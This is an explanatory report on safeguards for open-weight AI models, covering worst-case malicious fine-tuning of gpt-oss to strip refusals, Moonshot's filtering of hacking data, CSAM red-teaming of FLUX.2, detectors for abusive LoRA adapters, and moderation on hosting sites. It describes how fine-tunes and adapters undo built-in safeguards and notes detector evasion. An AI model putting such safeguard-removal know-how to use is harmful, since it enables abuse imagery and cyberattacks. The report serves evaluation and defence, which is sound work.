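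The ability to draw children is hardly specialised knowledge, since pictures of children are common on the web, but unlike a tendency to be rude, it depends on having seen particular material. The filtered models that Creţu and colleagues trained regained this ability quickly, so filtering seems less effective for pictures than for laboratory biology.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by checking how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about its fine-tunes. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, the team tried to make the most dangerous versions of it they could in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release these versions.

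The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build an equally good one from scratch. Since the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, they were probably at least as capable as most real attackers.

They compared the modified models with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the open Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web search.

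In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been concealing any ability. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. In simulated attacks on computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

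The test could still have underestimated the danger, because the researchers had limited training material and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. However, they also did not give the competing open models the same malicious training, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to what is already available, since a series of models that each add very little could together push open models past a dangerous level.

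OpenAI has set a useful precedent, but an image developer could not lawfully run the same test for CSAM.

Wallace and colleagues also provide some evidence on partial filtering. In addition to removing hazardous documents, OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, which it had not done for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After training both models to stop refusing, the researchers found no sign that gpt-oss had less biology knowledge. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who deleted every document that their filter caught. If a fact appears in hundreds of documents, a model can still learn it after half of them are removed. Wallace and colleagues suggested a possible advantage of this result: if the missing half made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by putting it back.

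### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Beijing company, filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model it announced in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much more common.

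Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which allows an estimate of the cuts' effect. The table gives results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

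The cuts achieved Moonshot's stated aim. The released version did not beat DeepSeek's model on this test, although the uncut version would have. The share of tasks that the model failed also doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. Without the cuts, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. That would have been far too little if the aim had been to keep the new model from being more dangerous than K3.

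There are two likely reasons. First, Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could not remove anything that K3 had already learned. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. Finding a flaw in order to repair it involves much of the same work as an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists attack and defence in cybersecurity as an example of abilities so closely intertwined that researchers do not know whether filtering can separate them.

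The 81% is also the model's score before any retraining. Someone who taught it the missing material might raise that score close to the unfiltered version's 90.5%, or above it with enough effort.

K3's size offers some protection for now. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that misuse is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Open image generators are far smaller, and hobbyists fine-tune them at home.

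## How FLUX.2 was tested for images that are illegal to make

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss can't lawfully be repeated for CSAM in many countries, because producing such an image is a crime even for a tester. Black Forest Labs, a German company, hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its FLUX.2 image models for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery before release. Cinder did not test fine-tunes of the models. A newer technique can check some fine-tunes without producing an image, but nobody has yet shown that it works on base models.

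### Safeguards in FLUX.2

FLUX.2 models generate pictures from text and can edit pictures that a user supplies. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes five open-weight versions. The largest, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion parameters. The four klein models have 4 to 9 billion and are meant to run on people's own computers.

The company filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data, partly to stop users from combining lawful features into an unlawful picture. The IWF helped with the CSAM. The company then trained the models further, over several rounds, to suppress certain concepts in generated and edited pictures. Both safeguards are in the weights, so everyone who downloads a model gets them.

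The remaining safeguards depend on the people who run the models. Black Forest Labs supplies external filters, and says the licences for its most capable open models require people to use the filters and forbid unlawful uses. FLUX.2 dev and the two 9-billion-parameter klein models have a non-commercial licence. The two smallest models are the easiest of the five to run and fine-tune at home, and their open-source licence, Apache 2.0, doesn't require filters. The company also looks for misuse after release and sends takedown requests.

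### Cinder's results

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development, so Black Forest Labs could see whether its later training was working while it could still change the model. The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked for prohibited content openly, and others disguised the request or tried to assemble the content from harmless parts. People then judged the pictures by the apparent age of anyone shown, any nudity or sexual content, and whether a real person was identifiable.

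The later training reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and the klein models had the fewest. Cinder also ran the tests on other companies' open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its own models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. The comparison between checkpoints is more informative, because models from different companies differ in many ways besides their safeguards.

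Neither comparison shows how often FLUX.2 failed, because the company published each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Suppose the worst model produced prohibited content for 40% of the prompts and a FLUX.2 model for 4%. The FLUX.2 model would have a tenth of the worst model's failure rate but would still fail about 152 times in 3,800 prompts. A person with a 4% chance of success per attempt needs 74 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, according to the formula that Creţu and colleagues used. A hosted service might suspend the person's account long before the 74th attempt, but nobody monitors attempts when the model runs on a home computer.

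Further tests suggested that a business running FLUX.2 as a service could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities with standard moderation.

### Fine-tunes of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs says the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or adding a LoRA adapter. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power needed to misuse the models. That is plausible, but it published no measurement of the increase.

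Cinder's results are decent evidence of how FLUX.2 behaves when someone downloads it and only types prompts or uploads pictures. They are much weaker evidence of how it behaves after further training. The 77–98% reduction came from later training, which is the easiest kind of safeguard to undo in other models, and the data filter that Creţu and colleagues tested also lost most of its effect. FLUX.2 may hold up better than the models in those studies, but Cinder's tests can't show whether it does.

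In many countries, the company could lawfully have measured part of this by fine-tuning FLUX.2 on harmless pictures, and separately on lawful pictures of nude adults, then checking how quickly each version regained the ability to draw nudity. This would have tested one of the main barriers to producing CSAM, though not the model's ability to produce it.

### Why developers test something else

Kale and colleagues describe who may possess, train on or generate CSAM, mainly under American law. With narrow exceptions, AI developers may not possess it or train on it. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC may hold it and use it to train detection software, but may not generate it. Only law enforcement may generate it to test a model, and police forces may lack the money or expertise to do so. Developers therefore test stand-ins or avoid the subject. Black Forest Labs says that people labelled some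 pictures as potential CSAM, but it doesn't explain which legal rules applied to Cinder's work.

One alternative is to test separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw adult nudity. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports Thorn's suggestion that developers should assume a model that can draw both can produce CSAM. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not measure how readily the model combines the two. A model might also pass only because it cannot draw nudity, and a user could then add that ability with an adapter. Creţu and colleagues did test a combination, using a child in glasses as a stand-in, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem how well results from stand-ins carry over to real abuse material.

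The restrictions also slow down people who build safeguards. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to review CSAM. He said Thorn would do more testing itself if it were clear which parts of the testing were legally risky.

### Legal room for testers

The United States has no federal exception for testing, and testers cannot be sure beforehand which outputs will be illegal. Mai and colleagues explain that in 2002 the Supreme Court held that wholly synthetic images were protected speech unless they were obscene or showed an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene depictions. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on community standards and on its artistic or scientific value.

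Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM allows adversarial testing, but it does not protect testers from federal charges. AI companies can't provide that protection by promising not to sue researchers, because, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes, such promises cover civil liability, not criminal liability.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow law protecting companies that test their models. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the letter. Because offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. She has also met political resistance from people who see any such law as a favour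 to big technology companies.

Britain has gone further in law. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for these risks (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Section 111 of the resulting Act lets the government authorise organisations to test for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery. AI developers and charities such as the IWF could qualify, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. But Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the scheme was not yet operating.

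Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess a model that someone has made or adapted to produce CSAM. The offence has defences for people working to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the regulator Ofcom. A tester might be able to rely on the first defence, but would have to prove it in court. That defence covers the model, not any pictures the tester makes with it. The UK government's factsheet on the Act says the testing scheme can also permit organisations to possess such models.

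Recital 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the EU's ban on certain AI systems that generate CSAM should not prevent activity for which national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the law does not treat the activity as unauthorised. One example it gives is legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. This is helpful, but a recital only explains a law and cannot create a defence, so a tester still needs one under the criminal law of the country concerned. The wording also fits a provider checking its own system better than a researcher making fine-tunes to see how a safeguard fails.

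Even storing a suspect model may be illegal. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether this covers a model's weights, which do not store pictures the way a zip file does. One study they cite looked for copies of 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and recovered only 109 near-copies. Small adapters may memorise more, but researchers have studied them less.

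### Gaussian probing

Testers who cannot look at a model's pictures can instead examine how it processes its inputs. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Gaussian probing to tell whether a LoRA adapter was trained on CSAM. The researchers came from MIT, Boston University and Thorn.

The tester adds the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. The model starts removing noise as usual, while software records the activations in selected layers, which are the numbers that one part of the network passes to the next. The software never turns the result into a picture. It averages the activations over many random inputs:

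$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ random inputs, and $H^{(t)}$ is the set of activations at step $t$ of $T$. The result, $\Phi(\Delta)$, is a list of numbers used as the adapter's fingerprint. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which fingerprints belong to adapters trained on ordinary pictures, adult pornography or CSAM.

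For a small change to the weights, the effect on the activations is roughly

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu)-H^{(t)}(0;\nu)\approx J_t\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$$

where $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ lists the changes to the weights and $J_t$ measures how sensitive the activations are to each of them. Changes that hardly affect the model's calculations therefore hardly affect the fingerprint. This should make the method harder to fool with superficial changes to the file.

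Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, with varied settings. They compared two ways of telling the adapters apart, probing and a classifier that used a compressed version of the raw weights. The raw-weight classifier sometimes did better than probing on adapters trained on datasets it had not seen. But it could also distinguish adapters trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, so it was partly recognising the quirks of each dataset.

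This weakness mattered when the researchers tested adapters from Civitai. Adapters trained on pornography tended to change the weights more, and the raw-weight classifier used that difference in size to identify them. After the researchers made the changes equal in size, its score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

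### Results on adapters trained on CSAM

The researchers then tested adapters that offenders had made to generate CSAM. Authorised organisations kept the adapters, and the researchers never possessed them or any CSAM. They do not disclose how they arranged access. For comparison, they used about 1,000 adapters from Civitai, some trained on ordinary pictures and others on adult sexual content.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX.1 dev |
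|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM adapters tested | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| Random inputs per adapter | 512 | 512 | 4 |
| CSAM adapters identified | All | All | All |
| Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4.21% |

The method also flagged about 2–4% of the adapters trained on adult pornography. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may really have been trained on CSAM, so the flags may not all be errors.

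The method caught all 18 adapters, but one that missed 15% of such adapters would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. A method that missed about 4% would have roughly the same chance of catching all 74 FLUX.1 adapters. These calculations assume that the tested adapters are typical of those offenders make, which nobody outside the authorised organisations can check. The researchers say their results do not establish near-perfect detection in practice.

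False alarms would be a bigger problem on a large hosting site. Suppose a site screens 100,000 ordinary adapters and 100 trained on CSAM. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 1,000 harmless adapters along with the 100 harmful ones. At the FLUX.1 rate, it would flag 4,210 harmless adapters. The method could greatly reduce the number of adapters that need closer review, but if the site deleted everything it flagged, most of the deleted adapters would be harmless.

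### Reading the weights alone

Gaussian probing requires the tester to run the model, which takes a graphics processor. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, tried to avoid this. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, started from an idealised adapter that makes a single, simple change, $\Delta W$, to a matrix of weights. Its effect on an input $x$ is

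$$\Delta W\,x=\gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs the adapter responds to, $w$ is what the adapter adds to the network's calculations, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, recovers the direction of $w$ from $\Delta W$. In a real adapter, it gives the direction of the strongest change. The researchers trained a classifier on these directions from several layers.

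The researchers worked only with harmless adapters and used the age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in for CSAM. On adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method scored 0.993 at distinguishing children, youths and adults, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a wider range of subjects, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 against 0.976, and combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The age classifier did not confidently misclassify any of 627 adapters on unrelated subjects.

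These are strong results for recognising age, but an adapter for illustrating children's books also depicts children. To identify adapters that produce CSAM, the method would have to detect sexual content in combination with children, which Africa and colleagues did not test. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method and withheld the details. Gaussian probing has better evidence for now because its developers tested it on the adapters it is meant to detect.

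Other proposals are further from use. Yuan, Ma and colleagues developed an earlier way to audit shared models in *What Lurks Within?* (2025), but Suriyakumar and colleagues say it needs sample images of the concept, which makes it unlawful for CSAM. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (February 2026) addresses nearly the same question as the Gaussian probing paper, which is whether an investigator can tell that someone fine-tuned a model on illegal pictures without generating any such pictures. It proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including the model's parameters and the path it takes from noise towards a picture. Using several signals might make evasion harder, but the study leaves controlled experiments to future work, so it has no accuracy figures to compare with those for probing.

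### Adapters that look harmless separately

MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* quotes Suriyakumar as saying that platforms and police can now test whether a model is "capable of generating CSAM". The paper makes the narrower claim that Gaussian probing looks for signs that someone trained an adapter directly on such material. The method does not measure everything the adapted model can do, and the paper leaves open whether a similar one could assess a base model such as FLUX.2.

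This leaves a gap when adapters are combined. One adapter might add the likeness of a real child from ordinary photographs, and another might add adult nudity. A correct classifier would pass both because neither was trained on CSAM, yet a user could load them together. Mai and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for investigators who seize several components, none of which is clearly an abuse generator by itself. Researchers have studied how base models combine concepts, but they cannot yet reliably measure what each add-on contributes to the result.

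## Open video models and the sites that host their fine-tunes

A method like Gaussian probing would be most useful to hosting sites, which can check a fine-tune before anyone downloads it. Civitai now hosts thousands of adapters for video generators, some made for explicit content. The developers of these generators have reported few safeguards, so a lot depends on what the sites allow. In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, but users moved thousands of the banned files to Hugging Face, which was slow to remove them.

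### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which open video models people use for explicit content. They began with the general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. This gave them ten families, each consisting of one developer's releases and any modified versions of them.

The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most didn't show how many results a search had found. They chose six Reddit forums (three for AI art in general and three for explicit material), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. They searched each for the name of every model family, and used the adult-content filter on Civitai and the archive to separate out explicit results. They also counted how many videos on Civitai each model had made.

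The table gives each family's share of the explicit results, with its share of the other results in brackets.

| Family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | not available |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |
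| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.5% (10.9%) | 5.9% (2.5%) | 1.0% (6.1%) |
| The other six together | 7.9% (40.7%) | 8.5% (23.8%) | under 0.1% (under 0.1%) |

Four model families account for over 90% of the explicit results in every column. Kamachee and colleagues describe all four as disproportionately used for explicit content, but only Wan 2.x has a larger share of the explicit results than of the other results in all three columns. The remaining three families each do so in just one column.

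Much of Wan's lead also comes from its general popularity. It generated about 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai and about 91% of the others. The model counts are better evidence that people favour Wan for explicit work in particular, because the ratio of explicit models to other models is about 2.2 times as high for Wan as for HunyuanVideo.

Search counts are a rough proxy for use, because each result is one post or file regardless of how many people use it. Some model names are also ordinary words. Mochi 1, for example, shares its name with a Japanese rice cake, which may partly explain why it had 13.6% of the non-explicit model results and only 0.7% of the explicit ones. A model that appears on both Civitai and the archive may count twice. The counts also leave out videos that people make by animating an image generator's output, which Kamachee and colleagues say are a substantial fraction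 of AI videos online.

### What the developers reported

Alibaba says in one sentence of Wan's technical report that it scored all the training data for explicit content and filtered out what was inappropriate. It doesn't give the cut-off or the amount removed. Kamachee and colleagues infer from Wan's popularity that the filter was not a strong safeguard.

That is likely, but Wan may instead have been so much better than other open video models that people were willing to teach it what the filter had removed. By contrast, hardly anyone made explicit fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 2 after Stability AI filtered its training data, perhaps because version 1 was just as good and needed no retraining. If this explanation is right, filtering deters people mainly when they have a decent alternative, and a developer with the best model can't rely on it. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell which explanation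 is right without knowing what the original model could do.

Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would help, but none of the ten developers reported doing so. The technical report for Nvidia's Cosmos describes tests for sexual content and CSAM, but only on the model as released. No developer reported a staged release, in which a company first offers the model online, watches how people misuse it, fixes what it can and then publishes the weights. The online stage is the last chance to learn from real users while a fix can still reach everyone.

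### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai once encouraged users to make models of real people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users request a model of a style or person and reward the best entry with a virtual currency that they could buy with real money. The reporters found at least one request for a private person with no significant public presence online.

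Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai later banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from the likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, which stopped serving the site from 23 May 2025. According to LA Weekly, the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content.

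That month Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. It attributed the decision partly to new rules in the United States and Europe. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

Payment firms have achieved more here than most licences have, but their pressure is imprecise. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hosting site, Tensor.Art, responded to it by restricting pornography as well as depictions of celebrities. Those restrictions affect lawful pictures of invented adults as well as abuse. Card companies have no duty to weigh the prevention of abuse against the loss of lawful content, and they cannot put pressure on a site that does not need card payments.

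Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the banned models. Users had already begun an organised effort to save copies, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. Some of the material there depicted celebrities as they looked when they were minors. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

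Hugging Face had rules against this. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes a ban on sexual content "created without explicit consent" and another on any sexual content involving minors. But these rules are harder to apply to models than Civitai's rule, which only requires a moderator to decide whether a model depicts a real person. A model that reproduces an actress's face is not itself sexual content, so a moderator at Hugging Face has to judge what people will use it for, unless the uploader has given it an explicit name. Many of the models had explicit names, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

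### Enforcement in 2026

Hugging Face also lets people run models on its own servers through web pages called Spaces, where a user can upload a photograph and ask for changes without downloading anything. In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published tests of the most popular image-editing Spaces. Seven of the top nine removed a woman's clothes when plainly asked to, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited had any sign of moderation.

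The researchers also set up their own Spaces to see what people would ask for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual. According to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, 95% targeted women, and 6.7% targeted a minor. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note by the group's researchers Bouchaud and Faddoul, puts the share targeting children at up to 4.5%. The two figures for minors may have different denominators, since 6.7% of the sexual requests would be about 4.9% of all requests.

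These percentages describe only people who found a free image editor on one site. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) notes that a language model did some of the classifying and that the audit left out private Spaces. The finding is still damaging for Hugging Face, because Spaces run on the company's own machines, where it could require a filter.

The evidence on Civitai is weaker. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words that often appear in the names of models made for abuse. They found more than 29,000 models, a large part of them on Civitai. Many may be harmless, because the words also have innocent uses, but the search suggests there are far more suspicious files than moderators could check individually.

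### Recognising a fine-tune

To enforce a rule on fine-tunes, a site has to identify a file's base model, find out what the file does, and recognise it if someone uploads it again.

A site needs to know which base model a fine-tune came from because licences differ between models. When Stability AI tightened its terms, for instance, Civitai had to separate fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which the new terms covered, from fine-tunes of SDXL, which Civitai said the terms did not cover. A site also needs the right base model to test an adapter, because an adapter does nothing on its own. Uploaders usually name the base model, but they can be wrong or dishonest.

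The site can partly check which model an adapter is for by inspecting the file. An adapter's matrices have to fit the layers they change, so the site can normally identify the generation of model from their dimensions. It can't identify the specific model this way, because a fine-tune of SDXL has the same dimensions as SDXL.

With a complete model, the site can compare the weights directly. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same layer in two files, their similarity is

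$$s=\frac{\langle W_1,W_2\rangle}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one layer by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The bottom divides by the overall size of both layers, so that $s$ can't exceed 1. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so a fine-tune and its base score close to 1 on most large layers. Two models trained from different random starting weights score close to 0, even if they have the same design and produce similar pictures. The score identifies a model's family well but is less useful for recent ancestry, because users often average several fine-tunes of one base model and the result resembles all of them.

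Screening the file is harder. A site can easily check names, descriptions and sample pictures, but a careful uploader can make all three look innocent. The site could instead run the model and inspect the results. Bouchaud and Faddoul point out that explicit output alone does not show that a tool can make non-consensual intimate imagery, because people also make explicit pictures with consent. They propose checking whether the person in the input photograph is still recognisable in the output. A site could run this test on photographs of adults who have agreed to it.

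That would separate a tool that undresses real people from one that draws invented people, which is the distinction a site needs. It can't establish consent, so the site would have to ban the capability or find another way to check who is in the picture. For CSAM, the site would need a method that never produces a picture, such as Gaussian probing.

Blocking re-uploads is the easiest of the three when the copies are exact. The site calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, for each file it deletes and refuses any upload with the same hash. If users moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face unaltered, a shared list of hashes would have caught all 5,000 at upload. Companies already exchange warnings about child exploitation through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, and hosting sites could share hashes of banned models in the same way.

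An ordinary hash changes completely when any part of the file changes, even a part that has no effect on the pictures. To catch altered copies, the site could apply the similarity formula to the change each adapter makes, $BA$. It should compare the products rather than $B$ and $A$ separately, because different pairs of matrices can give the same product. A high score would be a reason for a person to review the file.

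### Licences that travel with the model

A developer can try to bind people it never deals with by requiring each user to pass the restrictions on. Stable Diffusion version 1 had such a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, among other things. Anyone who distributes the model or a fine-tune of it must impose at least the same restrictions on the recipients, who must do the same if they distribute it further.

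The chain breaks as soon as one person leaves the terms out. People who modify a model and upload it again often do this, though exactly how often is uncertain. The developer could still sue whoever broke the chain, but it would have to find that person, who may be anonymous and in another country. Later users may never have seen the restrictions, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

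Many video models have no such restriction to pass on to their fine-tunes. Kamachee and colleagues found that the licences for five of the ten families, including Wan, do not mention non-consensual intimate imagery. Alibaba released Wan under Apache 2.0, which lets people use and modify the model for any purpose. The two smallest FLUX.2 models have the same licence.

There is little sign that a licence's wording affects what people make. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections prohibiting non-consensual intimate imagery, yet the model accounted for more of the explicit results on Reddit than Wan did. Some of those results will have been lawful, so not all of them breached the licence. But if people who make explicit videos avoided models with strict licences, Stable Video Diffusion should have accounted for fewer of the results.

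Licences are more useful against companies, because a hosting site or an online service is easy to find and has something to lose, as Civitai's response to Stability AI's new terms suggests. A developer that wants its restrictions to be followed would do better to write them for these businesses, for instance by requiring any service that runs the model to filter its output.

### Filters on online services

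An online service can check each picture before the customer sees it, even if the service uses an open model. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends using hash matching, which recognises copies of known abuse images, and a classifier, which estimates whether a new image is likely to be CSAM. Hash matching can't recognise newly generated images, so it helps mainly when someone uploads a known image to alter it.

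In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that it had trained with help from NCMEC, the American reporting centre. The company estimated that, on images uploaded by its own users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that each flagged picture was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same improvement, because finding about as many abusive pictures with roughly half as many flags nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct.

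Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results. At fal, which runs image and video models online, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The companies measured different things, so these figures are not comparable.

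None of the figures from OpenAI's own users show how many abusive images both tools miss. The classifier's published documentation has better evidence, because it reports how many known CSAM images the main signal caught. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signal caught about 61.3% of images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% of images for the other racial groups.

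That is a serious gap, and a service that relied on this signal alone would protect some children much less than others. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the numbers, since the makers of competing classifiers do not, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers are any better. They expect similar biases elsewhere and want OpenAI to investigate the cause.

The classifier is free for organisations that OpenAI approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an applicant must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. A hosting site could meet these conditions and use the classifier to check the sample pictures that people post with their fine-tunes, but someone running Wan at home has no reason to apply.

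A filter also depends on the company that runs it, because keeping a model closed lets a company block harmful output but doesn't ensure that it will. The Grok chatbot runs on its developer's own servers, yet in January 2026 people used its image-editing feature to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

### Does extra effort reduce abuse?

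Many tools already exist for making sexual images of someone without her consent. Ding and Suresh (2025) describe a collection of open face-swapping models and nearly 200 programs that let people with no technical skill make these images within minutes.

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that such tools make restrictions on new models pointless. They compare deepfakes to online piracy and cite a study that found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They expect a similar effect from restricting new models, partly because many people who make deepfakes are teenagers with little skill.

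The comparison with piracy is helpful but imperfect. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal version of a fake nude picture of a classmate. Someone who wants one may give up or search longer, and the piracy figures cannot show which is more common. Removing links from search results is also much more like deleting a fine-tune from a hosting site than like building a restriction into a model.

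The point about teenagers also supports closing apps and filtering Spaces more than it supports restrictions in the weights. A teenager who uses a ready-made app never modifies a model. The app's maker does that once for all its customers, so a restriction in the weights works here only if it stops the maker, who has the skill and a financial reason to get around it. Closing the app or putting a filter on a Space affects the teenager directly.

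Some users would no doubt switch tools after a refusal, but probably not all of them. The people who sent sexual requests to AI Forensics' Spaces could have used a program built for the purpose, but they tried a general image editor on a well-known site, so convenience evidently matters to them.

How much a restriction achieves also depends on whether one counts images or victims. In an invented example, 1,000 people would make such images if it took one click. Of these, 700 would make two images each but give up if it became harder, while the other 300 would make 100 each either way. A restriction that stops the 700 prevents only 1,400 of 31,400 images, or about 4%. But if each person targets a different victim, it spares 700 of 1,000 victims. Counting only the images in circulation could easily miss most of the benefit.

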